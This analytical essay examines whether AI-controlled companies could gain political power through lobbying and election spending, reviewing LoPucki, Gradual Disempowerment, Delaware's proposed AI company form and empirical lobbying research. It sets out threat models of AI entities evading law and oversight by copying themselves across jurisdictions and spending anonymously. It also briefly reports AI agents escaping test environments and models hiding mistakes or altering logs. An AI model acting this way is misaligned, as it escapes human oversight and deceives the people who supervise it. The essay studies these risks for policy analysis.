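Bayern argued that this adds little danger, because a program could do the same things with the help of one willing person. LoPucki replies that a person makes a difference in three ways. Almost any human controller would refuse to go beyond some point, while an algorithm may have no such limit. Governments can imprison a person, and friends and colleagues can shame one. An algorithm can also control many companies at once, because it can be copied almost instantly.

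Copying also protects an algorithm against new laws. LoPucki imagines ten jurisdictions that are each 90% likely to ban companies of this kind. If the algorithm has a company in each, one will survive on average. If the ten decisions are independent, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. In practice the decisions would probably be linked, because a scandal that led one legislature to act would influence the others, and that would lower the chance of survival.

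The rest of LoPucki's argument depends on competition between governments to register companies. Governments earn fees from registrations, and in the mid-2000s these provided more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue. A state that demands more information or imposes more limits loses companies, which can register elsewhere under the internal affairs doctrine. An existing company can leave too, for example by merging into a new one in a place with looser rules. LoPucki checked eight foreign jurisdictions and found that six offered companies at least one way in and one way out, while China and Japan offered neither.

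So he thinks reform would probably come too late. Governments would have to regulate advanced AI directly, forbid algorithms to control companies, make every company reveal its beneficial owners, and trace money across borders in real time. By the time legislatures considered these measures, profitable AI-controlled companies might already exist. They would probably have a constitutional right to spend money on the debate about their own regulation, and could do so anonymously.

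Events since 2018 have only partly supported LoPucki's pessimism. He noted that forecasters had given an earlier version of a federal ownership-reporting bill a 1% chance of passing. Congress passed such a law in 2021, but in 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it.

LoPucki's argument about competition is also weaker for political spending than for survival. Federal election law applies to a company whether it registers in Delaware or Nevada, and a company that moves abroad becomes a foreign one, which may not spend on American elections. Moving might therefore save an AI-controlled company from dissolution without helping it to spend. The government also doesn't have to change an algorithm's goals to deter illegal spending. LoPucki accepts that it may deter an algorithm from particular methods, and a penalty that outweighed the benefit of spending illegally would do that.

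### If policy is for sale, why do companies spend so little?

In a short 1972 article called "The Purchase of Politicians", the economist Gordon Tullock asked why companies spend so little on politics. Government decisions are worth enormous sums to the companies they affect, so if money could buy them, companies should bid the price up close to that value. They spend far less. Even the record lobbying total for 2025 was less than a thousandth of the roughly $7 trillion that the federal government spends in a year, and federal regulations and tariffs shift a great deal of money on top of that.

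The simplest explanation is that the money doesn't work very well. Suppose the storage company's exemption would save it $10 million a year, and that it spends the 2025 average of $320,000 on lobbying. If the exemption lasted one year, the lobbying would pay for itself by raising the chance of success by 3.2 percentage points. If it lasted ten years, about a third of a point would be enough. We would therefore expect many companies to lobby, but only a tiny share of the country's millions of businesses do, perhaps because the rest have concluded that lobbying would barely improve their chances.

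But low spending has other possible explanations, and some of them fit Pistono and Yampolskiy's view better. Bribery law stops officials from charging what a decision is worth, so a company that wants their attention pays only for the lobbyist's time. Influence would then be both cheap and effective. Companies may also underspend because each hopes that its competitors will pay for a campaign that benefits them all. An algorithm that controlled many companies would have less of this problem. LoPucki points out that identical copies of an algorithm can predict one another's behaviour, so they could cooperate without an agreement.

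An AI-controlled company might also differ from the companies in Tullock's puzzle, which mostly want profit and so stop spending when another dollar of lobbying would return less than a dollar. A company whose controller wanted a particular law for its own sake could keep spending long after that. Ordinary companies' spending is therefore a poor guide to what a determined spender could achieve, though it does suggest that such a spender would have to overpay. Large sums also attract opponents, as both AI networks found in the 2026 primaries.

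An AI spender would also risk a public backlash, which Tullock had no reason to consider. If people found out that an AI-controlled company had paid for a campaign, they would probably turn against it. The candidate would have to explain why the company wanted them in Congress, and opponents could easily use its support against them in advertisements. Officials who had met the company's lobbyists would have a reason to reverse whatever they had done for it.

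The response to Delaware's plan for companies managed by AI gives this expectation some support. James Comer, the Republican who chairs the House oversight committee, wrote to the governor to demand documents, according to Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026). Frank Burns, a Democratic state legislator, also objected to the plan and said that concerns about AI are not partisan. But both men objected to protecting the owners of such companies from liability, not to political spending. Burns also suspected that the state mainly wanted registration fees.

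Public hostility also has no effect until it leads to a decision. In a 2015 Bloomberg poll that LoPucki cites, 78% of respondents wanted *Citizens United* overturned, and it is still the law. Anger at one candidate's AI donor could work much faster, because voters can act on it at the next election. But they have to learn about the donor first, and they might never identify a company that gave through a nonprofit. The view that AI money is especially weak depends on a backlash, and therefore on somebody discovering the donor, while the broader view that political money is weak does not.

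### Influence that nobody hides

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. Voting and consumer choice give people deliberate control, but this dependence protects them even when they are not paying attention. The protection would weaken if AI replaced people in most of these roles, even with no secret spender and no plan.

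Competition pushes owners to hand more authority to AI managers because their rivals have done so. A firm whose AI manager makes better and faster decisions gains an advantage, and a firm that insists on checking every decision falls behind. The firms also have reasons to seek laws that favour AI management, and their profits pay for the lobbying. The laws bring further profits, which can pay for more lobbying.

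This could look ordinary at the storage company. Suppose the company has a human owner and an AI manager, and a state requires a person to approve every large contract. The manager reports that the rule costs the company $2 million a year and recommends that its trade association oppose it. The owner agrees because the figures are right and competitors are complaining too. If the legislature repeals the rule, fewer contracts throughout the industry will have a person's approval. Everyone involved has filed truthful reports, and the owner consented to the lobbying.

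This firm is not an AI-controlled company, because its owner can still overrule the manager. If the owner hasn't done so for ten years, that may be hard to notice from outside the firm, or even from inside. Disclosure may not solve this problem, because a rule that revealed the beneficial owner would reveal a real person who does own the firm.

Kulveit and colleagues think the state would change as well. They compare it to countries that live on oil revenue, whose rulers need less from taxpayers and so have less reason to listen to them. A government that drew most of its revenue from the profits of AI-run firms might also have less reason to listen to its citizens. Politicians would still need votes, wherever the taxes came from, but they argue that elections could continue while meaning less, because politicians would rely on AI systems to advise them on which laws to pass and to draft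 them.

Several parts of this argument are testable, but so far the evidence is thin. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry's long campaign to influence laws and public attitudes, which shows that firms can use profits to obtain policies that harm people. But people ran those firms, so the campaign is weak evidence about whether AI managers would lobby more or differently. The claim that careful firms lose to careless ones holds only where the law lets firms choose. All airlines must employ pilots, for example, so none loses business to a rival that doesn't. Firms could lobby against such rules, and Kulveit and colleagues expect them to, since the more money a restriction costs, the stronger the incentive to get round it. They therefore treat limits on AI's role mostly as stopgaps.

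A later paper, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), criticises this family of scenarios for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. That assumption needs defending, because people who were losing their incomes would have strong reasons to interrupt the process and, for some time, the votes to do it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that attempts to protect people in one area can fail because of pressure from another, as when firms use their growing wealth to change the law and public opinion. This explains how resistance might fail, but it doesn't show that it would.

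They suggest ways to find out, including tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much money they spend without supervision and what part they play in lobbying. Tracking their part in lobbying would be especially useful here, because a lobbying report names the client and the lobbyist but not which person or AI system decided to hire the lobbyist.

In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development if they later wanted to. One of the 15 ways he lists is the growing influence of AI developers. He expects their leaders to lobby against restraint, since they tend to believe in the technology and stand to gain from it personally. They could also use their own AI systems to persuade the public. He cites a case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated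 news site that attacked its critics.

Yet Barnett rates company influence as reversible, a rating he gives to only four of the 15 problems. He rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. But he also thinks company influence worsens two other problems, including society's dependence on AI, which he considers difficult to reverse. So even if a government could end a lobby's influence, the economy might already depend on what the lobby had obtained. The ratings are one researcher's judgements and aren't derived from data, but they do count against the idea that political influence, once bought, is necessarily permanent.

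### Recognising the company in order to control it

*Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, July 2026) argues for giving AI-run companies their own legal form. John Nay founded Norm Ai, a company that builds law and regulation into AI systems, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's secretary of state. In their proposed "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, an AI agent would manage the daily business, and one member, a person or another company, would be responsible for keeping the AIC funded.

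Like LoPucki, they think a ban would probably fail. AI agents can already do business, they argue, and if no American state gives them a lawful way to operate, the activity will move abroad or onto anonymous systems that no court can reach. A legal form would give injured people somebody to sue and officials a company to examine. The company would have to log its activities and tell the people it deals with what it is. It would have to apply to join a supervised trial, and officials could suspend it if it misbehaved. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez add that earlier forms of company were also controversial at first and later became common.

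This is a strong reply to the fear of hidden controllers, because much of LoPucki's argument depends on governments not knowing which companies an algorithm runs, and an AIC would be on a list. If an AIC hired a lobbyist, a reporter could find out in minutes that the client was an AI-run company. An AIC would also remain under some human control, through its member and the state's powers, so it might never become an AI-controlled company in the full sense.

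Registration is voluntary, so the companies that apply are likely to be those with the least to hide. An AI that wanted secret influence could use an ordinary LLC with a human signatory. To make registration worth more than secrecy, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez offer protection from liability. The member would not have to pay the company's debts unless it failed to fund the company adequately or used it for fraud or a deliberate breach of the law.

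Most critics have attacked that bargain. Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, told the Financial Times that the most likely result was "an overly generous liability shield", according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*. Burns told Delaware Public Media that it would encourage companies to use riskier models. David Hoffman, of the University of Pennsylvania, called the idea "a solution in search of a problem" and worried about "outsourcing liability", in remarks quoted in WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*. Patibanda-Sanchez answered that the state wants to settle who is liable when an agent does wrong, not to remove liability. Her answer would be more convincing if the member had to bear more of that liability.

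Other critics doubt that Delaware would supervise these companies adequately. Christopher Bruner, a law professor at the University of Georgia, told WHYY that Delaware has no overall plan for dealing with the harm they might cause. Stephanie Hansen, a Democratic state senator, pointed to recent incidents in which AI agents escaped from test environments. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the state subcommittee behind the proposal, replied that those were failures of technical containment, whereas Delaware is proposing legal supervision.

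The distinction is fair, but legal supervision still needs reliable information. AI developers have disclosed cases in which their models hid mistakes, and a log is of little use if the agent it describes can alter it. In background material that WHYY obtained, Norm Ai's executives concede that an agent's behaviour "may not be fully predictable".

Nay also has a commercial interest in the plan. His company leads the partnership that is developing the framework, and Delaware paid it $10,000 for consulting in September 2026. Burns's suspicion about registration fees would also fit LoPucki's theory. TechRadar quotes the investor Mark Cuban, who urged governors in search of revenue to let AI agents form companies because "First to market makes a killing". All of this gives the legislature a reason to examine the terms closely, though it doesn't make the argument for legal recognition wrong. The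 bill is waiting for the session that starts in January 2027, according to *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), a late-November review by the law firm Fasken.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write about contracts, debts and harm, and they don't mention lobbying or elections. A log and a named member would help a court after an accident. But political influence usually leaves nobody with an injury to sue over, so someone would need a reason other than a lawsuit to read the log.

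### Where the views part

The views differ most clearly in how much they depend on money changing policy. Pistono and Yampolskiy's argument requires a large effect, enough for one hidden spender to gain control of a legislature. Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires much less, because very small effects from thousands of firms pressing for similar changes may add up to a large one. Evidence that a typical lobbying campaign achieves little would therefore weaken the first argument far more than the second. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez's argument is compatible with either small or large effects.

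How long the effect lasts matters most to people who expect influence to compound, because a favourable law makes the next one easier to obtain only if it stays in force. Barnett's ratings suggest that governments could undo company influence, while Kulveit and colleagues fear changes that nobody would still be able to undo. If exposure led officials to reverse what an AI-controlled company had obtained, the company would have bought only a temporary advantage.

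LoPucki thinks governments mostly cannot identify a company's controller, while Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez think they can if the company has a reason to come forward. The expectation of a public backlash also depends on whether the controller can be identified, since voters cannot punish a spender they don't know about. Identification matters least to the argument by Kulveit and colleagues, because the firms they describe have owners that anyone can name.

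LoPucki, Yampolskiy, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez all doubt that governments can keep AI out of companies. LoPucki concludes that this is a disaster in the making, while Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez conclude that the law should accommodate AI-controlled companies. But banning these companies and banning their political spending are separate measures. Competition between states for company registrations is an obstacle to banning the companies. Congress doesn't sell registrations, and it could ban political spending by AI-controlled companies. The main obstacle to that ban would be the First Amendment.

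## What lobbying money has obtained

Whether banning political spending by AI-controlled companies is worth a First Amendment fight depends partly on what the spending obtains. Some economists have found that lobbying returned more than $200 for every dollar spent, but political scientists who follow lobbying campaigns from start to finish often find that the side with more money does no better than its opponents. Much of the disagreement arises because the two groups measure different things.

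### The 2004 tax holiday

The largest estimates come from one law, the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004. American companies at the time generally owed US tax on their subsidiaries' foreign profits only when they brought the money home, so many left it abroad. The act gave them one year to bring it back at a top rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, 2009) used audited tax disclosures to compare what companies saved with what they had spent lobbying for the provision. The companies got back more than $220 for every dollar, a return of 22,000%. According to a newspaper report quoted in the Tax Research UK blog post *22,000%*, 93 companies spent a total of $283 million and saved over $62 billion. The drug maker Eli Lilly spent $8.52 million and gained more than $2 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor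 (2009).

These figures don't show that lobbying produced the savings. The calculation attributes the whole amount to lobbying, which assumes that Congress would certainly have refused the tax break if nobody had lobbied for it. If the provision had a 50% chance of passing anyway, at most half the savings can be attributed to lobbying. The calculation also compares the holiday with a 35% tax that many companies could have avoided by leaving the money abroad. And a company could use the low rate without spending anything on lobbying. KALW (2012), a San Francisco radio station, reported that the law helped hundreds of multinationals.

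The law was also unusual. Stephen Mazza told the Monitor that nobody knows whether such returns are normal, because the direct benefit of lobbying is usually impossible to estimate. A study of one successful law leaves out whatever companies spent on similar ideas that failed.

Chen, Gunny and Ramanna (2014), in *Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004*, studied the same law with a method meant to isolate the effect of lobbying. Companies with a lot of money abroad had more reason to lobby and also more tax to save, so a simple comparison can't separate the effect of lobbying from the effect of having more money abroad. The standard remedy is to find a factor that affects a company's tax bill only through its lobbying, and to use only the part of its lobbying that this factor explains. With this method, an extra $1 million of lobbying was associated with about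 $32 million in tax savings for the median company, which is about a seventh of the earlier estimate but still a very large return. The estimate depends on having found a suitable factor, which is difficult because most things that make a company lobby about foreign profits also affect its tax on them. De Figueiredo and Richter (2013), in *Advancing the Empirical Research on Lobbying*, devote much of their review of the field to problems of this kind.

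### Lobbying and ordinary tax bills

In *Lobbying and Taxes* (2009), Richter, Samphantharak and Timmons studied all American companies that publish financial statements, rather than the effects of a single law. Companies that spent more on lobbying in one year paid a lower effective tax rate (tax as a share of profit) the next. For the average company that lobbied, 1% more spending was associated with a rate 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points lower.

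The lobbying came before the tax cut, which makes it more plausible that one caused the other. But a company planning a large investment might lobby about its tax treatment this year and claim deductions next year that it would have received anyway. The size of the estimate is also hard to accept. For a company with a $320,000 lobbying budget and $100 million in taxable profit, it implies that spending another $3,200 on lobbying would save between $500,000 and $1.6 million in tax. At the upper end, raising the budget by a quarter would eliminate the entire tax, which was then 35%. The relationship can't hold for more than very small changes, and it probably reflects other differences between companies that lobby a lot and those that lobby a little.

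In *Futility and Free-Riding*, Drope and Hansen (2017) also looked for an effect of lobbying on tax rates, using a large random sample of American companies from 1998 to 2005. They reached a more sceptical conclusion.

Share prices also suggest that investors thought lobbying was worth something to companies. In 2007 Congress restricted what lobbyists could do for members and raised the penalties for breaking the rules. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *How Does Lobbying Regulations Affect the Stock Prices of Firms* reports that shares in companies that lobbied heavily did 0.7% worse than expected over three days and 1.4% worse over 21 days. Investors may have been wrong about the value of lobbying, and other news could have affected share prices over the 21 days.

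Most of this research also relies on lobbying reports that are often incomplete. Cunningham (2025) checked reports on tax lobbying and found that only 68.4% complied fully with the disclosure law. The share fell from almost 90% in 2008 to less than 50% in 2017, and reports filed for larger companies were less likely to comply.

### A tiny chance of a very large gain

*Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang, 2015) estimates how much lobbying spending improved companies' chances of getting the energy policies they wanted from the Congress of 2007–2008. Kang used software to compare the text of 445 bills and sort their sections into 538 separate policies. Tracking policies separately matters because a policy can become law even if its original bill fails. For example, one energy bill in that Congress would have extended a tax credit for solar power. The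 bill failed, but Congress later put the extension into the law that rescued the banks.

Kang grouped the largest energy lobbyists into four coalitions: coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewables. In her model, each coalition decides which policies to support or oppose and how much to spend on each, knowing that the others are doing the same. Congress enacted 45 of the 538 policies. Kang estimated that lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law by only 0.05 percentage points on average, and by about 0.4 points at most. Yet the coalitions made an average net gain of $1.37 to $1.52 per dollar spent, because a typical policy was worth more than $500 million to them.

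An example with round numbers shows how both findings can be true. Suppose a policy is worth $1 billion to an industry, and the industry spends $200,000 lobbying for it. If this raises the policy's chances by 0.05 percentage points, or one in 2,000, the expected gain is $1 billion × 0.0005 = $500,000. Subtracting the cost leaves an average net gain of $300,000, a return of 150%. But 1,999 times out of 2,000, the lobbying does not change the outcome.

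The storage company has much less at stake. Its exemption would save $100 million over ten years, so the same improvement in its chances would be worth $50,000, and it would lose $150,000 of its $200,000. An AI-controlled company trying to make money would do better to leave this kind of lobbying to industries with more to gain, or to share the cost through a trade association.

Kang also calculated how much a coalition could change a policy's chances if no other coalition lobbied on it and conditions were those in which its money would have the most effect. The table adds how much the outcome would have to be worth for the spending to pay for itself.

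| Spending | Increase in chance if the coalition supports the policy | Value needed to break even | Decrease in chance if it opposes the policy | Value needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.005 points | $20 million | 0.12 points | $0.8 million |
| $66,000 | 0.017 points | $390 million | 0.40 points | $17 million |
| $3 million | 0.050 points | $6 billion | 1.19 points | $250 million |

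The first $1,000 has a tenth of the effect of $3 million, and opposing a policy works more than twenty times as well as supporting one. The opponents' advantage is less certain. The margin of error for an opponent spending $3 million includes no effect, and Kang notes that the gap between supporters and opponents may disappear if the model assumes a different relationship between money and votes. However, some independent evidence supports the opponents' advantage. Researchers studying the climate bill Congress considered in 2009 found that lobbying by companies expecting to lose from it was significantly more effective, according to Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*.

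Kang's model cannot be used to test whether companies waste their lobbying money, because she assumed that they don't. Lobbying reports give a company's total spending but not how much went to each policy, so she assumed that a coalition stops spending on a policy when another dollar would bring in less than a dollar. She checked one result against outside figures. For 27 policies, mostly on renewable energy, Congress had stated how much the government would spend, and the average was $736 million. Her estimate of the value of a policy aimed at renewable energy was $770 million.

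Kang's model predicts that about 5% of the 78 policies on which no coalition lobbied would have become law, but none did. Lobbyists may have ignored hopeless proposals, or lobbying may matter more than Kang estimated. Her figures also cover only policies that somebody had already put into a bill. In a summary for a general audience, *Lobbying can have a small effect on policy enactment* (2015), she warns that lobbyists may shape which policies Congress considers. The storage company's lobbyist would be trying to do this when offering a committee's staff a ready-made exemption.

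### Why the richer side often loses

The best-known evidence that money matters little comes from *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by a team of political scientists led by Frank Baumgartner. *Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007) describes how the team randomly selected 98 issues before the federal government, conducted more than 300 interviews, gathered information on over 1,200 organisations and followed each issue for four years. Organisations with more money were no more likely to be on the winning side. The side that spent more on lobbying got what it wanted on 52% of the issues where the team could compare the two sides, which is close to chance. According to the publisher's description of the book, carried by Chicago Reference, 60% of lobbying campaigns failed to change policy, and resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and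 failure.

The campaign to abolish a 3% tax on telephone bills shows how a well-funded and popular cause can fail. Congress introduced the tax in 1898 to help pay for the Spanish–American War. Nearly a hundred organisations wanted it gone, including telephone companies and consumer groups, and they hired a former White House counsel to lobby for them. Nobody organised against them. In May 2000 the House passed the bill with only two votes against, but Senate leaders had other priorities and the session ended. By the next Congress the budget surplus had disappeared, and the bill died in committee. Opponents of the tax won a partial victory in the courts in 2006.

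The findings on the 98 issues don't rule out an effect from lobbying. Organisations spend more when they expect a hard fight, and their rivals then do the same, so heavy spending may go with failure even where it helps. Leech and colleagues also found that rich and poor organisations often worked together. The telephone companies had money, for example, while the consumer groups made the cause look less selfish. When both sides include rich organisations, comparing winners with losers reveals little about the effect of money. Many existing policies also reflect earlier lobbying. A company that won a tax break in 1990, for instance, doesn't need to win it again.

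Research on campaign donations has produced similar results. In 2003, Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed nearly 40 studies of whether donations from political action committees changed how members of Congress voted. In about three-quarters of cases, the donations had no statistically significant effect or appeared to move votes against what the donors wanted. These studies, too, had trouble separating cause from effect, because organisations tend to give to politicians who already agree with them. They also looked only at recorded votes, and most bills die before reaching one.

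Another large study seems to contradict Baumgartner's team. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared policy outcomes with the positions of 30 leading interest groups and the ten industries that lobbied most, on more than 2,000 opinion poll questions. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) reports that these positions predicted outcomes much better than public opinion did. But this doesn't show that the groups caused the outcomes. Most proposals for change fail, so a group that usually opposes change will usually appear to win, whether or not anyone listened to it.

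### Money and meetings

There is better evidence that money gets people meetings. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman ran an experiment with a political organisation that was asking 191 congressional offices to meet its local members. The members who wanted to attend had all donated to political campaigns. The organisation told randomly chosen offices that these members were donors, and told the other offices only that they were constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when told the visitors were donors.

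The offices that heard about the donations were chosen at random, so the difference is very unlikely to reflect which politicians already agreed with the group. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence of causation than any of the tax-rate studies. But it measured access and doesn't show that the meetings changed a vote or a bill. Leech and colleagues report that earlier researchers had also had less success linking donations to policy outcomes than to access and committee work, although some disputed even those last two links.

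The bans on corporate gifts and straw donors would stop an AI-controlled company from copying these donors directly, but it could hire a lobbyist who gives their own money to candidates, as many lobbyists do. The lobbyist might then get the half-hour with a senator's staff, and the company would benefit from a relationship it had not paid to create.

### Quiet requests and contested ones

Differences in opposition may help explain why the studies' results differ. A tax break can be worth a lot to a few companies and cost each taxpayer so little that nobody organises against it. Richter and colleagues found that the breaks they linked to lobbying were valuable to individual companies but cost the government fairly little. By contrast, most of the 98 issues Baumgartner studied had at least two organised sides, and only 16 had one. Narrow, technical requests that few people notice therefore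 probably succeed more often than contested ones. But none of these studies tested that directly, and the telephone tax shows that a cause without opponents can still fail if Congress doesn't find time for it.

If an AI-controlled company ran the storage business, its least visible request might be a clarification of tax rules that let it write off a certain kind of server faster. Tax lawyers and competitors would notice, but the competitors would benefit too. A request for lower electricity prices would attract more attention, because state regulators hold hearings on prices and groups that represent households would point out that other customers might have to pay more.

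A campaign to repeal a state's requirement that a person approve large contracts would be even more visible. The company and its trade association could call the requirement red tape, but unions and consumer groups would have a clear reason to defend it. Lobbying for a law that lets companies operate with no human in charge would be the most visible of all. Even Delaware's plan, which requires each company to have a responsible member, drew objections.

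So the laws that would do most to make an AI-controlled company secure are also the hardest for it to obtain openly. But it might not need them. If Bayern is right that existing LLC statutes already allow companies without members, such a company would mainly want legislatures to leave those statutes alone, which is much easier to lobby for. Kang, drawing on the work of Baumgartner's team, explains why defenders of existing law have an advantage. They need to stop a bill at only one stage, while its supporters must get it through all of them, and they can always warn that a change might have unexpected effects.

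A legislature might consider a bill to dissolve any LLC that had gone 90 days without a human member. A lobbyist could truthfully argue that the bill might destroy a family business while the owner's children were settling the estate. Other companies and some lawyers would probably make the same argument for their own reasons, and an AI-controlled company could join them without drawing much attention. It would lose this advantage if a scandal made AI-controlled companies the subject of the debate, because legislators would then have something to gain from passing the bill.

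### What AI makes cheaper

In January 2023 John Nay, who later co-wrote the case for Delaware's plan, published *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*, an early test of a language model doing a lobbyist's work. Nay (2023) gave an OpenAI model a bill's title and summary, along with a company's description of its business, and asked whether the bill was relevant to the company. The model was right in 75.1% of 485 cases. Answering "not relevant" every time would have been right in 70.9%, or about 20 fewer cases. But OpenAI's previous model was right in only 52.2%, and Nay expected the improvement to continue. Both models are now long out of date.

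Nay also had the model write letters to the bills' sponsors. One bill would have required the government's Medicare programme to negotiate drug prices, which threatened a drug company's income. The model's first letter, written for the company, praised the negotiations. Nay then told the model that the company wanted higher profits and fewer restrictions, and that the letter should present its requests as serving some broader purpose. The second letter asked that negotiators take the cost of research into account, which is closer to what a real drug lobbyist would write. Nay didn't test whether either letter would persuade anyone. He worried that companies would supervise such systems less and less, and argued that AI should not make law.

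In the same month, Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, and Bruce Schneier, a security expert, described a more ambitious use of the technology in *AI and Political Lobbying*, an essay on Schneier on Security. They argued that the main danger was AI's ability to choose the right target. A system that understood the relationships within a legislature could find the member with the most influence over a subject, then write the message most likely to persuade that person. It could also work in many states at once, whereas human lobbying firms usually specialise in one because procedures differ so much. In *Machine Learning Featurizations for AI Hacking of Political Systems*, Sanders and Schneier (2021) suggest that a program could treat a legislature as a network of people and relationships and predict, for instance, a member's unstated position from the positions of close colleagues. They present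 this as speculation and did not build such a system.

Cheaper monitoring and drafting could matter a great deal if Kang is right that the first few dollars of lobbying have the largest effect. In her model, spending $1,000 in support of a policy raises its chances by 0.005 percentage points, which would be worth $5,000 to the storage company seeking its $100 million exemption. Companies can't usually buy $1,000 of lobbying, because no lobbying firm would take a client for so little. An AI system already running the company could read every bill and write to the relevant committee for perhaps less than that. It could then try for hundreds of small advantages that aren't worth a human lobbyist's fee. These figures are only a rough guide, since Kang's estimates come from coalitions that typically spent tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars on each policy and paid for meetings as well as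 letters.

The advantage would also shrink as other people used the same tools. Opponents could monitor bills just as cheaply, so fewer requests would go unnoticed. Officials who received ten times as many well-written letters would probably pay less attention to each one. Sanders and Schneier report that the Federal Communications Commission is believed to have received at least a million automatically drafted comments on its internet rules around 2017. In 2019, as a test, a Harvard student used a text-generation program to submit 1,001 comments on a Medicaid proposal. Agencies don't have to count comments as votes, however. A single comment that finds a real error in a proposed rule may achieve more than a million copies of the same complaint, and an AI system might be good at writing that kind of comment too.

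AI helps much less with earning trust. Leech and colleagues found that most lobbying is done with officials who already share the lobbyist's aims, often almost as a team. A congressional aide who passes on a lobbyist's figures risks embarrassment if they are wrong, and will prefer a lobbyist whose figures have been right before. Building that record takes years. Sanders and Schneier likewise thought that lobbying would still need insiders who could walk the halls of a legislature, and they expected AI to help the already powerful most. They also thought that humans would have to supply the money for the foreseeable future, but an AI-controlled company with paying customers could use its own revenue.

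The storage company would still need insiders. It could hire a well-known lobbying firm and immediately benefit from relationships the firm had built over decades. But the lobbyist would be putting those relationships at risk. An aide who later learned that the lobbyist had been speaking for a company no human controlled might not take the lobbyist's next call, whoever the client was. A careful lobbyist would therefore have a reason to find out who was really giving the instructions, although a large enough fee might weaken it.

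## What election spending has obtained

An AI-controlled company might find it easier to spend on elections than to lobby senators, because a lobbyist needs officials' trust, while voters who see a television advertisement never meet the company that paid for it. Its money could persuade people to vote differently in a general election, help a candidate win a low-turnout primary, or frighten legislators who are never targeted themselves but have watched it happen to a colleague.

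### Changing votes in November

The best-known evidence on whether campaigns change votes is Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), which combined 40 existing field experiments with nine new ones. In a typical experiment, a campaign visited, phoned or wrote to a randomly chosen group of voters and left a similar group alone. The paper's best estimate of the effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero.

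They found two exceptions. Contact months before the election sometimes changed people's minds, but the effect had usually faded by election day. Campaigns also had some success when a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the campaign worked to find the voters who would care about it. Most of the 49 experiments tested personal contact and mail, so they are weaker evidence about television.

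Later research found that advertising had small effects that were probably not zero. *The Small Effects of Political Advertising* (Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments in which about 34,000 people were shown advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign. The average advertisement moved vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from no effect. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (John Sides, Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw, 2022) covers real elections from 2000 to 2018 and finds that advertising mattered much more in races for lower offices than in presidential races, probably because voters know less about those candidates.

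An effect of half a point can still decide a very close election. But a donor can't be sure in advance which race will be that close, and the other side usually advertises too. According to *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, Elon Musk spent about $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas in 2026, but Democrats won nearly all the statewide races.

### Winning a primary

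Campaign spending is more likely to change votes in a primary than in a general election. All the candidates belong to the same party, so the party label doesn't help voters choose between them, and many voters know little about any of them. Kalla and Broockman found that campaign contact changed votes in primaries.

A primary also has fewer voters to persuade. Suppose 50,000 people vote in a House primary and the leader is ahead by four points, or 2,000 votes. The race would be tied if 1,000 of the leader's voters switched to the runner-up. In a Senate election with five million voters, erasing a four-point lead would take 100,000 switches. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*, by Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), estimates that ordinary campaign methods cost about $100 per persuaded voter. At that price, closing the gap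 would cost $100,000 in the primary and $10 million in the Senate race. The real price in a November election could be many times higher if Kalla and Broockman's estimate of zero effect is nearly right.

The 2026 results loosely fit this pattern. Molly White, who writes the newsletter Citation Needed, tracked spending by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), she reports that crypto groups put $48.5 million into competitive primaries and runoffs, $30.8 million of which backed winners. Fairshake, the largest of these groups, won only one of its four competitive general-election races.

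Small sums can also accompany a win. American Mission, the Republican arm of Leading the Future, spent about $372,000 airing an advertisement for Chris Gober, who won his primary in Texas, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). He might have won without it. Crypto groups spent about $10 million against Juliana Stratton in the Illinois Democratic Senate primary, and she won by nearly eight points. Fortune (2026) reported that AI and crypto companies "spent big and lost often" in that state's primaries. Money is more useful in a primary, but a strong candidate can still win despite heavy opposing spending.

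### Does a winning candidate repay the company?

A company that helps elect a candidate gains only if the winner then helps the company. In *Quid Pro Quo?* (2020), Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch tested whether this happens by studying companies whose corporate PACs had given to candidates in very close races. Luck largely decides who wins a race by a few hundred votes, and therefore which companies have supported the winner. If supporting a winner is valuable, a company's shares should do better after its candidate narrowly wins than after its candidate narrowly loses.

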